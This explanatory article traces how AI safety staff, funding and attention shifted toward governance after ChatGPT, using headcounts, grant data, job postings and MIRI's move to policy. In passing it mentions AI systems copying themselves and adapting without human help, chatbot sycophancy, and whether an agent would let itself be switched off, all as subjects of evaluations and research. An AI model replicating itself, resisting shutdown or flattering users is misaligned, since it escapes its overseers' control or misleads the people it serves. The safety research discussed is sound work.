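# The Shift of AI Safety Effort from Technical Research to Governance after 2022

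## What did AI safety work look like before ChatGPT, and what changed in 2023?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. In the narrower sense, the AI safety field is the people and organisations whose main aim is to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. For most of its short history, the field treated this mainly as the research problem of how to build powerful systems that reliably do what their developers intend. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, governments took an interest, and a growing share of the field's people, money and public effort went into policy, government testing bodies and campaigning. Many people describe this as a shift from technical research to governance. How well that description fits depends on where the field started and what moved.

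### The field in 2022

AI safety was a tiny field before ChatGPT. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, estimated that around 300 people worldwide worked directly on reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent disempowerment of humanity. About two thirds of them did technical research. Spending on reducing the worst risks was roughly $50 million in 2020, compared with billions on making AI more capable.

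In December 2022 80,000 Hours raised the figure to 400, three quarters of them technical. A follow-up post, *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), explains the increase as a better estimate of much the same field. The new figure averaged three counts, in full-time equivalents (two half-time workers make one). A database called AI Watch gave 196 technical and 151 governance workers. A count that included more academics gave 580 and 100, and another list of organisations gave 267 and 81. The technical share therefore ranges from 56% to 85% across the counts, and the 90% confidence interval for the total runs from 200 to 1,000. All three counts show a technical majority, so that finding is fairly reliable, but the estimates are too imprecise to detect a later change of a few percentage points.

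Technical safety research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems reliable, understandable and safe. Alignment research is the part that tries to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In a well-known example from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a formula. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which looked more like a backflip. A second program learned to predict the answers from about 900 of them, and the robot practised until it scored well on those predictions.

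Learning from human feedback was one of the main technical approaches by 2022, and OpenAI used it to turn a raw text predictor into ChatGPT. Interpretability researchers try to work out which computations inside a trained neural network produce which behaviour. Scalable oversight researchers study how people can supervise a system on work they cannot check themselves. One proposal is to have one model criticise another's answer so that a human judge can spot flaws. Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on how goal-directed agents reason, for example on whether an ideal agent would let its makers switch it off. Its long-time home was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California.

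Governance work aims to reduce AI risk through policy research, advocacy, public communication, and rule-making by governments or companies. Its largest early venture was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, set up to advise officials on AI and security. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, launched it in January 2019 with $55 million over five years. CSET's director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency, and other founding staff had worked at the CIA and the Pentagon. Open Philanthropy's grant write-up, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), predicted that demands for government action would become more frequent as AI improved, and warned that security officials tended to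 equate technological superiority with safety.

By 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and over $100 million for 2019 to 2025. So governance had substantial funding well before ChatGPT, although CSET studies security and technology broadly and only some of its staff would count as part of the AI safety field.

Funders of AI governance work were unsure what to ask governments to do. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written around the end of 2020, Open Philanthropy said it did not know whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would lower the risk of catastrophe or raise it, for instance by favouring countries with weaker safety standards. The possibility of doing harm lowers a grant's expected value. A hypothetical $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing has an expected value of 40 units. If 20 percentage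 points of that 60% become a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, and each expected unit of benefit costs twice as much.

Open Philanthropy faced this doubt more often in governance than in its technical alignment grants. In its note on the CSET grant, it listed premature regulation among the risks. It therefore gave more of its governance money to research, training and advice than to campaigns.

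Technical and governance work have always overlapped. Of the 37 grants in Open Philanthropy's 2020 list, 15 only partly funded governance, and the 2017 grant to OpenAI also supported technical alignment work. Evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do, are even harder to classify. By 2023, a non-profit called ARC Evals had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether unreleased models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. This is engineering work, but its results bear on whether a company should release a product. Technical work that informs or enforces policy is commonly called technical AI governance. Whether a researcher who moves into it from an alignment team has left technical research depends on how the work is classified.

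### From ChatGPT to the Seoul summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the same month the FTX Future Fund, one of the field's newer donors, collapsed. Earlier language models had taken some skill to use, but anyone with a browser could talk to ChatGPT. The release gave people who worried about AI a far larger audience, though it created no governance jobs by itself. Within four months, some of these people were addressing that audience.

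*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, was the best-known appeal to governments that spring. It called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not do so quickly. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, but no leading company paused. It also gave policy staff a longer list of demands to work on: new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, audits, legal liability for harm, and public funding for technical safety research.

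A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, responded in TIME magazine that six months was far too little. Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with a limit on computing power that would fall over time and a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of the field holds its discussions, disagreed sharply about the article. One expected it to damage the field's credibility with people who cared about alignment but still wanted the benefits of AI. Another had shown it to four friends outside the field and found them more open to it than its critics assumed. A third described a strategic choice between speeding up alignment research while staying on good terms with the companies, and getting governments to slow AI down even if that angered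 them. The article came with no funding, but it brought the idea of a complete halt into public discussion, including at a White House press briefing.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign. The sentence proposed no policy, which probably helped. Officials and advisers who wanted to work on extinction risk could now cite the industry's own chief executives.

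By then the UK government had already committed an initial £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce. Its press release of 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* (2023), presented the taskforce mostly as a route to economic growth, national capability and better public services, with safety as one aim among several. In June ministers put the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth in charge. Within five months of the press release, the emphasis had moved to safety. On 7 September ministers renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce and told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk.

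The taskforce offered researchers jobs and access to frontier models. When Hogarth arrived, the technology department had one researcher with experience of frontier AI among some 1,500 civil servants. Eleven weeks later the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had hired people from DeepMind, Microsoft and non-profits such as Redwood Research, and the leading companies had promised it deep access to their models. It planned to work on evaluations, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and interpretability, which alignment teams also work on. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," the taskforce wrote in its second progress report, as Computer Weekly reported. That pitch seems to have worked, since by 30 October Hogarth (2023) reported that the research team had tripled in size.

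On the same day, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was probably more than any existing model had used. They had to report how they protected the model from theft and how it performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The tests were to cover whether the model could help with biological weapons, discover software vulnerabilities or replicate itself.

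This created work for people who understood both AI and government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write testing guidelines, and the Department of Energy had to build tools for measuring nuclear, chemical and biological threats. Federal agencies also had to appoint chief AI officers, though those posts mainly concerned the government's own use of AI. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

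The first global AI Safety Summit was held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, beginning two days after the order. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) lists the summit's results. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration on AI safety and agreed to an international review of the scientific evidence. Eleven countries agreed with the leading companies to collaborate on safety testing. The testing agreement mattered most for governance work because it gave public bodies a way to access models before release, though only with the companies' consent.

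Around the time of the summit, Britain turned its taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the US announced one inside NIST. By May 2024 the British institute had more than 30 technical researchers, planned to open an office in San Francisco, and had released its testing software for anyone to use. It had also signed an agreement with its American counterpart to coordinate their testing and research.

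Later that month, at a second summit, in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each framework would set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. The promises were voluntary, but they still created jobs inside the companies, which needed people to define the thresholds and test whether models had crossed them.

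### What "the shift" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different changes, which need not happen together.

The shift can mean that existing researchers changed jobs, as the taskforce's early hires from DeepMind and Redwood Research did, although many of them continued to do technical work in government. Some moves were short. David Krueger, who led an alignment research group at Cambridge, helped set up the taskforce but returned to academia and advocacy after six months, the AI Safety Institute reported in early 2024. A list of people who left research would include him but might well miss his return.

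Newcomers may choose policy where an earlier cohort would have chosen research. Any loss to alignment research would be very hard to count, because it would consist of people who never started rather than people who left. It may also be smaller than it looks. Hilton pointed out in 2022 that the field had few senior people who could train beginners, so some who went into policy might not have found a place in technical research anyway.

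The field's make-up can also change without anyone moving between technical work and governance, if money and attention grow faster on one side. Britain's £100 million was more than twice what the entire field had spent in 2020, although part of it was for computing infrastructure and public services. Suppose a field begins with 300 technical and 100 governance workers. If the technical side grows to 600 and governance to 500, the technical share drops from 75% to about 55%, even though the number of technical workers has doubled.

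## How large was the shift in people, money and attention?

### Two headcounts, three years apart

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the most direct figures on the shift. In 2022 McAleese had estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents worked on technical safety research and about 100 on non-technical work, including governance, advocacy and strategy research. The 2025 estimates were about 600 and 500. The non-technical share therefore rose from about 25% to 45%, even though the number of technical staff doubled.

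McAleese listed organisations, noted when each one started, and estimated how many of its staff worked on AI safety. Each estimate was an "intuitive guess" informed by team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. The technical list has 70 organisations, 67 of them still active in 2025, with 604 full-time equivalents between them. The non-technical estimate is 500, although the published table adds up to 489.

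Subtracting the 2022 count from the 2025 count is a risky way to measure growth because the two use different lists. McAleese included more organisations in 2025, and many of the additions had existed in 2022, so part of the increase comes from organisations missing from the first list. Estimates for organisations on both lists also jumped. The estimate for CSET rose from 10 people to 20, and the estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, rose from about 4 to 25. Someone who works at the Leverhulme Centre replied that perhaps a quarter of the 25 did relevant work, and McAleese accepted that the figure might be too high.

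One way to avoid this problem is to start from the 2025 list and work backwards. McAleese fitted curves to the data and found that technical staff grew by about 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. Undoing three years of growth gives 604 ÷ 1.21³ ≈ 341 technical workers and 500 ÷ 1.30³ ≈ 228 non-technical workers in 2022. On this calculation, the non-technical share was 40% in 2022 (228 of 569) and rose by 5 percentage points in three years instead of 20.

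The 2025 model's back-projection assumes that every organisation has had its 2025 staff since it opened, so it counts 30 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. All growth in the model therefore comes from new organisations, which leaves out hiring at existing ones. The 30% rate is also an average over fifteen years. It may be too high for the last three because the non-technical data fit a straight line well, and linear growth means a smaller percentage increase each year.

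If staffing at each organisation in the published tables had stayed constant, the technical organisations open by 2022 would have had 386 full-time equivalents that year and the non-technical ones 294, a non-technical share of 43%. McAleese's 2022 model instead assumed that organisations started tiny and grew steadily. If each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its 2025 size, the same tables give about 157 technical and 158 non-technical workers in 2022. The non-technical share would then have fallen afterwards, from 50% to 45%, because many of the technical groups opened in 2021 and 2022 and steady growth places most of their hiring in later years.

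| Basis of the 2022 figures | Technical | Non-technical | Non-technical share in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's count at the time | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| 2025 totals, projected back at the fitted growth rates | 341 | 228 | 40% |
| Organisations on the 2025 list that had opened by 2022, at 2025 staffing | 386 | 294 | 43% |
| The same organisations, growing steadily from one person each | 157 | 158 | 50% |

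The last row is hard to believe, because it has half as many technical researchers as McAleese counted in 2022. But it shows how much the estimates depend on when organisations hired, which the tables do not record. For example, the non-technical table lists 40 people at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research and training organisation, and the model uses that number for every year since 2018. Yet according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its research team grew from 11 to 17 in 2025.

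### Who counts, and as what

The technical table probably leaves out many people at AI companies. It lists 40 full-time equivalents at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but one reader told McAleese that DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40. McAleese looked for teams that worked on safety full time and inferred their size partly from their publications. That method misses staff who spend only part of their time on safety.

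Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson gives a much higher figure in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary, the column counted roughly 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined workforce. Mentat points out that the column does not define safety work consistently across the companies, so the 373 may include people McAleese would have put in other categories. Replacing McAleese's 85 with 373 would still cut the non-technical share in 2025 from 45% to about 35%.

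Both tables would also miss university machine-learning researchers who work on topics such as robustness but don't use the label "AI safety". When a reader raised this, McAleese agreed that the analysis counts people at AI safety organisations and uses them as a stand-in for the field. Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep going up. The 2022 post estimated fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and the 2025 post estimates more than 100. The reader suggested that the current total might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2, though part of the upward revision comes from the change of model.

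How evaluation organisations are classified affects the shares even more. McAleese's technical list has three organisations under "evals", all with a start date of 2023: METR (formerly ARC Evals) with 31 people, Apollo Research with 19, and the technical side of the UK's AI Security Institute with 50. Much of their work is meant to inform policy. Moving these 100 people to the non-technical list would leave 504 technical and 589 non-technical workers in 2025, a non-technical share of 54%. That is nine points higher than under the original classification, a larger difference than the whole rise in either the back-projection or the constant-staffing check.

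The tables show a substantial shift if evaluations count as governance, but a small one if they count as technical research. Both classifications are reasonable. The technical total grew in every version of the count, and even without evaluators it rose from 386 to 504 on the constant-staffing figures.

### Grants, budgets and promises

In 2026 a contributor to the field's online forums published a dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety, involving 129 organisations and people, from 2005 to June 2026. By its figures, governance grants grew from $0.4 million in 2018 to $1.5 million in 2020 and $3.6 million a year later. They reached $10.3 million in 2022, and the total for 2023 was $18.4 million. Technical safety received $24.6 million in 2023, so governance got 43% of the two combined, which is close to its share of people.

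Most of the 46-fold rise in annual governance grants between 2018 and 2023 came before ChatGPT, although the compiler describes it as an explosion after the release. The annual figure had already risen about 26-fold by 2022, and nearly all of that year's grants preceded ChatGPT, which came out only a month before the year ended. Grants rose a further 79% in 2023. Funders were moving into governance before the public took an interest, and they continued at a similar pace in dollar terms, adding $6.7 million in 2022 and $8.1 million in 2023.

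Growth in governance funding also looks much larger when measured from 2018 than from 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million to CSET over five years. That grant was three times the size of all the governance grants recorded for 2023 combined, but the series as quoted has no figure for 2019.

After 2023 the larger change was in who paid. The dataset itemises 79 grants and programmes totalling $763.6 million. Governments provided about $339 million, or 44%, nearly all of it from 2023 onwards. Britain contributed the most, with $159 million for its AI Security Institute and the earlier taskforce, and another $74 million from its research agency ARIA. Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union contributed smaller sums.

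Government money is hard to assign to either side of the supposed shift. The compiler puts large public programmes such as the British taskforce under "field-building", the biggest category in the dataset at $326 million, so much of what governments spend on safety counts as neither technical research nor governance. The taskforce hired technical researchers to answer policymakers' questions, so a reader could reasonably count its budget as either, and that choice would affect the totals far more than the $18.4 million and $24.6 million that philanthropists gave.

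Figures for the field's funding also mix several kinds of money that nobody should add together:

- An itemised grant is a stated amount to a stated recipient. An annual total is everything a funder gave in a year, so it already contains the itemised grants. Open Philanthropy appears in the dataset with $176.8 million of itemised grants and about $304.5 million in annual totals. Adding them would count much of the same money twice.
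- A pledge may never turn into a payment. The FTX Future Fund pledged about $160 million when it launched, and the dataset traces only $18.7 million to named AI safety recipients before the fund collapsed.
- Government programmes often run for years. Canada's C$50 million, or about $36.5 million, covers five years, so the yearly sum is nearer $7 million.
- Venture capital comes from investors who expect a return. Safety and security start-ups raised about $268 million of it, more than a third of that by one company, Protect AI.

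Grants are also a poor guide to how much research is done. The dataset has only about $1 million in itemised grants for interpretability, yet its keyword search finds 657 interpretability papers in 2025 alone. AI companies and universities presumably pay for most of that work from their own budgets, which are not recorded as grants. Governance researchers have fewer alternatives to philanthropy, so comparing grants will tend to overstate the relative size of the governance side.

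### Papers and recorded events

The number of technical papers rose much faster than the number of researchers. The same compiler ran one combined search for safety-related phrases on a large preprint server and found 351 papers in 2021, 427 in 2022, 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. The combined search counted each paper once, whereas a separate search for every topic would count a paper on interpretability and oversight twice. The compiler also dropped the bare word "interpretability" because it matched so many ordinary machine learning papers, and the count for that topic fell severalfold.

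The almost elevenfold rise in four years should still be discounted somewhat, because machine learning as a whole grew quickly and phrases that once marked a paper as safety research became common elsewhere. Papers on learning from human feedback and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, largely because chatbot developers made the technique a standard part of training. Many people who now publish on it are not particularly concerned with catastrophe.

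Conference papers allow a fairer comparison because safety papers can be measured as a share of the total. In 2022, 48 of the 4,998 papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) were about AI safety, or 1.0%. The share rose to 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025. In 2026, with NeurIPS still to come, it was 8.3% (999 of 11,979). A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts. Safety is hard to separate from neighbouring subjects such as factual accuracy, but misclassification alone can't explain an eightfold rise in the share.

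Much of this work comes from outside the AI safety field in the narrow sense. In 2019, 5 of 9 safety papers at these conferences had a link to a dedicated safety organisation, programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%, a steep fall in share even allowing for links that the search missed. This helps to explain how the number of papers grew ninefold between 2022 and 2025 while technical staff at safety organisations roughly doubled. Many university researchers took up the subject, and McAleese's tables leave most of them out.

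Governance research has no equally good series. McAleese found 45 researchers with the tag "AI governance" on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. Researchers choose these tags themselves, so the increase partly reflects the popularity of the term. Conference proceedings are a poor measure of governance research because governance researchers mostly write reports and briefings. Only 26 of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences since 2019 dealt with policy and governance.

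Excluding grants, governance's share of events in the history dataset rose from 15% (5 of 33) in 2022 and 2023 to 32% (26 of 82) from 2024 to mid-2026, but this may partly reflect how the compiler collected events. The compiler went through official documents and company announcements in detail for 2024 and 2025, but relied more on retrospective accounts for earlier years, which include only what their writers thought important. Summits and new laws are also easier to record than a year of unsuccessful alignment experiments, which usually leaves no specific date or official text.

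The dataset is also not fully independent of the headcounts. Its compiler took many new organisations from an analysis of the field's growth on the Effective Altruism Forum, apparently McAleese's, so the record 24 foundings in 2024 cannot confirm what McAleese's tables imply about that year. Within these limits, the event counts show that technical safety also gained ground, reaching about 60% of events in the latest period. The category that shrank was foundations and strategy, the philosophical and mathematical work with which the field began. It fell from 67% of events before 2014 to 6%, though the early figure rests on nine events.

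### Job advertisements and fellowships

Job advertisements show where organisations wanted to grow. 80,000 Hours listed an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month on its job board in 2023 and 105 in 2024, according to its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025). Demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023 and stayed high through 2024, though research was still the skill employers wanted most often. Government and company vacancies each briefly overtook those at non-profits in early 2024, soon after Britain and the US set up their AI safety institutes.

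The trend is harder to interpret because the board's editors choose which jobs to list. They look for roles that could reduce the largest risks from AI, and in August 2024 they moved governance above technical research in their career rankings. They may also list more policy jobs because they have come to value that work more highly. 80,000 Hours says it has become better at finding vacancies over the years, so some of the overall growth in listings comes from better searching.

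Weronika (2026), an Astra fellow who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum under a first name, analysed 3,654 postings from the same board between March 2023 and March 2026. Research skills appeared in 43% and policy skills in 24%. Nearly half of the policy jobs also called for research skills, so only 13% of all postings listed policy skills without research. "Research" here can include legal and policy research, so the 43% does not measure the share of alignment jobs.

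Policy jobs made up 55% of postings at public bodies, 30% at non-profits and 14% at AI companies, which most often wanted information security skills. The UK's AI Security Institute placed more than half of the public-sector advertisements, and it asked for research skills more often than policy skills (54% against 39%). Three quarters of the other public-sector postings listed policy skills. Weronika found policy skills in 34% of advertisements for leadership roles of all kinds and research skills in under 9%, though many senior jobs are never posted on public job boards.

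Policy skills were common in these three years of job postings, but research was more common. The data begin in March 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show whether it changed the job market. Postings are also an imprecise measure of hiring, because one vacancy can produce several advertisements and one advertisement can lead to several hires.

Training programmes are a better guide to what newcomers choose. MATS, one of the largest research fellowships in the field, received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made 126 offers. Applicants could select more than one track. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives these figures for each:

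| Track | Applied | Received an offer | Offers per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4 |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2 |

About three quarters of MATS applicants were interested in empirical technical research, and a fifth in policy and strategy. At most 37 of the 126 people offered places had selected at least one of the two governance tracks, and the number is lower if some selected both. MATS developed around alignment research, so its applicants lean towards technical work, but technical research still had far more people wanting to enter than places for them. MATS also expanded to three fellowships a year and added tracks in biosecurity and in founding new organisations (MATS, 2026).

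Governance programmes grew from a smaller base. In 2025 GovAI had a record 74 people on its three-month fellowships, which it ran in Washington as well as London for the first time. One estimate from spring 2026 put that year's graduates at 2,000 to 2,500 from technical research fellowships and somewhere in the mid-hundreds from governance fellowships. If that is roughly right, governance accounted for about a fifth of the field's trainees, well below its share of staff. The technical figure is about twice McAleese's 2025 count of the entire field, so either that count is far too low or many of these graduates will not find full-time safety jobs.

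### Growth, newcomers or departures

The numbers best support the view that governance and technical research both grew, but governance grew faster. Governance's share of the field probably rose by closer to 5 percentage points than 20, because the 25% starting point comes from a list that missed many governance organisations. New public bodies contributed a lot to this growth. The European Commission's AI Office, the policy side of the UK institute and the US institute account for 85 of the 195 non-technical posts at organisations that started after 2022, and their staff did not have to come from alignment teams.

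The evidence that newcomers chose policy over research is weaker. Employers advertised and filled more policy jobs after mid-2023. But there are no comparable figures for trainees from before 2022, and in 2026 most people entering through fellowships still took the technical route. Some governance recruits may be lawyers, economists or civil servants who would never have become alignment researchers.

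The best general evidence on existing researchers who changed jobs is testimony. When 80,000 Hours put governance first in 2024, it said in *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* that it knew of many people with technical talent and track records who were choosing governance because they thought they could make a bigger difference there. It gave no number, and it was explaining why it recommended the same move. McAleese's tables show one organisation making this switch. In 2024, MIRI moves from the technical list, where it had 10 people, to the non-technical list, as an advocacy organisation with 5.

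Headcounts would miss most moves from technical research into policy. Suppose 30 of the 300 technical researchers of 2022 had moved into policy by 2025. Technical research would have lost a tenth of its original researchers, but its headcount would still have doubled if 330 others had joined. The loss could have been serious if those 30 had supervised everyone else, but a headcount wouldn't show this because it counts a research director and a first-year fellow equally.

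## Why did some researchers conclude that alignment would not be solved in time?

Some researchers turned away from alignment because they expected dangerous AI to arrive before they could finish the work. The best-documented case is MIRI, which had studied the problem for about twenty years when its leaders ranked policy and public communication above research. A reader who welcomed MIRI's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum summarized the reasoning: if people can't speed up alignment work, they have to slow down the work that makes AI more capable.

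In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. AI that could cause human extinction may arrive soon.
2. Alignment research is too far from a solution to be ready by then.
3. Policy can delay dangerous AI.
4. So the next researcher or dollar should go to policy instead of alignment.

Steps 1 to 3 are factual claims about the future, which nobody can check yet. Step 4 is about the value of extra effort and does not follow from them. Someone could accept that alignment is badly behind and that governments could slow AI down, and still think one more alignment researcher would do more good than one more policy adviser. The argument also needs the premise that a given amount of effort reduces the risk more when it goes to policy. Step 3 has to mean that extra policy work makes governments more likely to act, not just that they are able to.

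### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment needs 15 more years of research at the present pace and dangerous AI is 8 years away. To solve alignment in time, either research would have to go 15 ÷ 8 = 1.875 times as fast, or policy would have to delay dangerous AI by 7 years. If research went 1.25 times as fast, it would take 15 ÷ 1.25 = 12 years, and policy would have to delay dangerous AI by only 4.

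The best route depends on what each part costs. Say that raising the pace of research by 0.25 costs $120 million each time, so that going from 1 to 1.875 costs $420 million. The total bill then varies with the price of a year's delay:

| Route | If a year's delay costs $20m | If it costs $50m | If it costs $200m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone (7 years' delay) | $140m | $350m | $1,400m |
| Research at 1.25 times the pace, plus 4 years' delay | $200m | $320m | $920m |
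| Research alone, at 1.875 times the pace | $420m | $420m | $420m |

Policy alone is cheapest in the first column, the mixture in the second, and research alone in the third. Alignment is equally late in all three, so knowing that it will be late is not enough to decide where the money should go. In reality, nobody can buy delay at a fixed price per year, and a campaign for a treaty might cost hundreds of millions and produce nothing.

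If alignment needed 60 years of research at the current pace, the work would have to go 7.5 times as fast to finish in eight years. With a 25% speed-up, it would still take 48 years, so policy measures would have to delay advanced AI by 40. Advocates are unlikely to win that much delay one year at a time, so the realistic options would be a very long halt or nothing. The view of MIRI's leaders is much closer to this scenario than to the one in which alignment needs 15 years.

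### How MIRI came to prefer policy

MIRI had changed strategy before. Yudkowsky and two co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, started it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would come with better morals. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, according to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and on a new, engineering-heavy research programme from 2017.

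MIRI's 2017 programme looked for a different way to build AI, one that would make a system's thinking transparent from the start. Developers train current systems by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network little by little until its outputs improve. Nobody designs the result piece by piece, so nobody fully understands it. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. Soares was unsure whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was flawed. Slow progress was part of the problem, because Soares saw the field as working to a deadline and thought research that moved too slowly was worth abandoning even if it might eventually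 succeed.

This failure is weak evidence about alignment research in general. MIRI kept most of the work private, so outsiders cannot easily judge its quality, and it deliberately avoided the machine-learning methods that many other alignment researchers studied. But its leaders were already pessimistic about most of the other proposals they had seen, and they did not become more optimistic about them after losing faith in their own.

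By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders already accepted something close to steps 1 and 2, but not yet step 3. They spent the next two years looking for better plans and supporting research on a smaller scale. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in 2023, explained in the January 2024 update that until recently MIRI had put much more hope in a technical solution than in an enforceable international agreement, even though the technical work had achieved little.

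In 2023, GPT-4 and its predecessor impressed some MIRI staff more than they had expected, which made them more pessimistic about how much time was left. The public and politicians also took extinction risk more seriously that year than MIRI had predicted. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. In December, Bourgon attended a Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

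In the update, MIRI therefore made an international halt on progress towards smarter-than-human AI its first objective. Communication came second and mainly served that aim, and research came third. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. Bourgon thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of was worse.

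Most of MIRI's researchers had taken part in a poll in the fall of 2023 about when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. A majority said under ten years, and the median was 9. The mean was 14.6, raised by one answer of 52. The respondents had chosen to work at MIRI, so the poll shows what the staff believed but is weak evidence for step 1. If anything, their timelines have since shortened. In *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its case, Rob Bensinger and colleagues (2025) wrote that they would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

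MIRI's update did not give a comparable estimate of how long alignment would take. Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should not attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to enhance human minds first, for example by copying them into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people this produced. On that view, no plausible increase in research funding could solve alignment in nine years. Other staff were more hopeful, so the institute's leaders were more confident in step 2 than the institute as a whole.

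### What became of the researchers

In January 2024 MIRI still planned to continue its alignment programmes. By June it had decided to part with its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, one of the best-known researchers in the area. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with separate funding, but concluded that the researchers should leave at the end of the month (MIRI, 2024).

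In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in August of having been out of a job for a little over a month. Even before the job ended, much of Demski's time for alignment research in the first half of the year had gone into the discussions that ended Demski's team at MIRI, and then into applying for grants and jobs.

MIRI's decision to stop supporting agent foundations research puzzled some of its supporters. One asked why an institute that wanted a pause would not sponsor the research that the pause was meant to make time for. Someone on MIRI's side replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in the research to keep supporting it, but personally thought it did more good than harm. Another supporter had drafted an open letter against the move but came to think that the team would be healthier elsewhere, since it could set its own agenda and control its own budget.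 A different commenter suggested that the research might then more easily attract funders who disagreed with MIRI's politics.

Meanwhile, MIRI was setting up a technical governance team. Harlan Stewart, who writes the institute's newsletter, announced in spring 2024 that Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett were its first members and that they wanted five to eight people by the end of the year. The team would look for weaknesses in AI companies' safety frameworks, propose alternative standards and answer consultations from bodies such as NIST and the EU. Aaron Scher joined from alignment research. According to a team biography, Scher did independent alignment research through MATS in 2023 and managed four student research teams working on interpretability and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Scher now studies how countries could verify that others are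 keeping an agreement on AI. This work still draws on technical knowledge, but its results would not be used to align models.

By December 2025, MIRI's governance team had drafted a treaty to halt the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was studying how inspectors could monitor the chips used to train AI. The communications team had about seven full-time staff (MIRI, 2025), more than the five people McAleese's tables give for the whole institute. The seven included Soares and Yudkowsky, who had led the 2017 research push and now worked mainly on persuading the public. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had become a bestseller that September.

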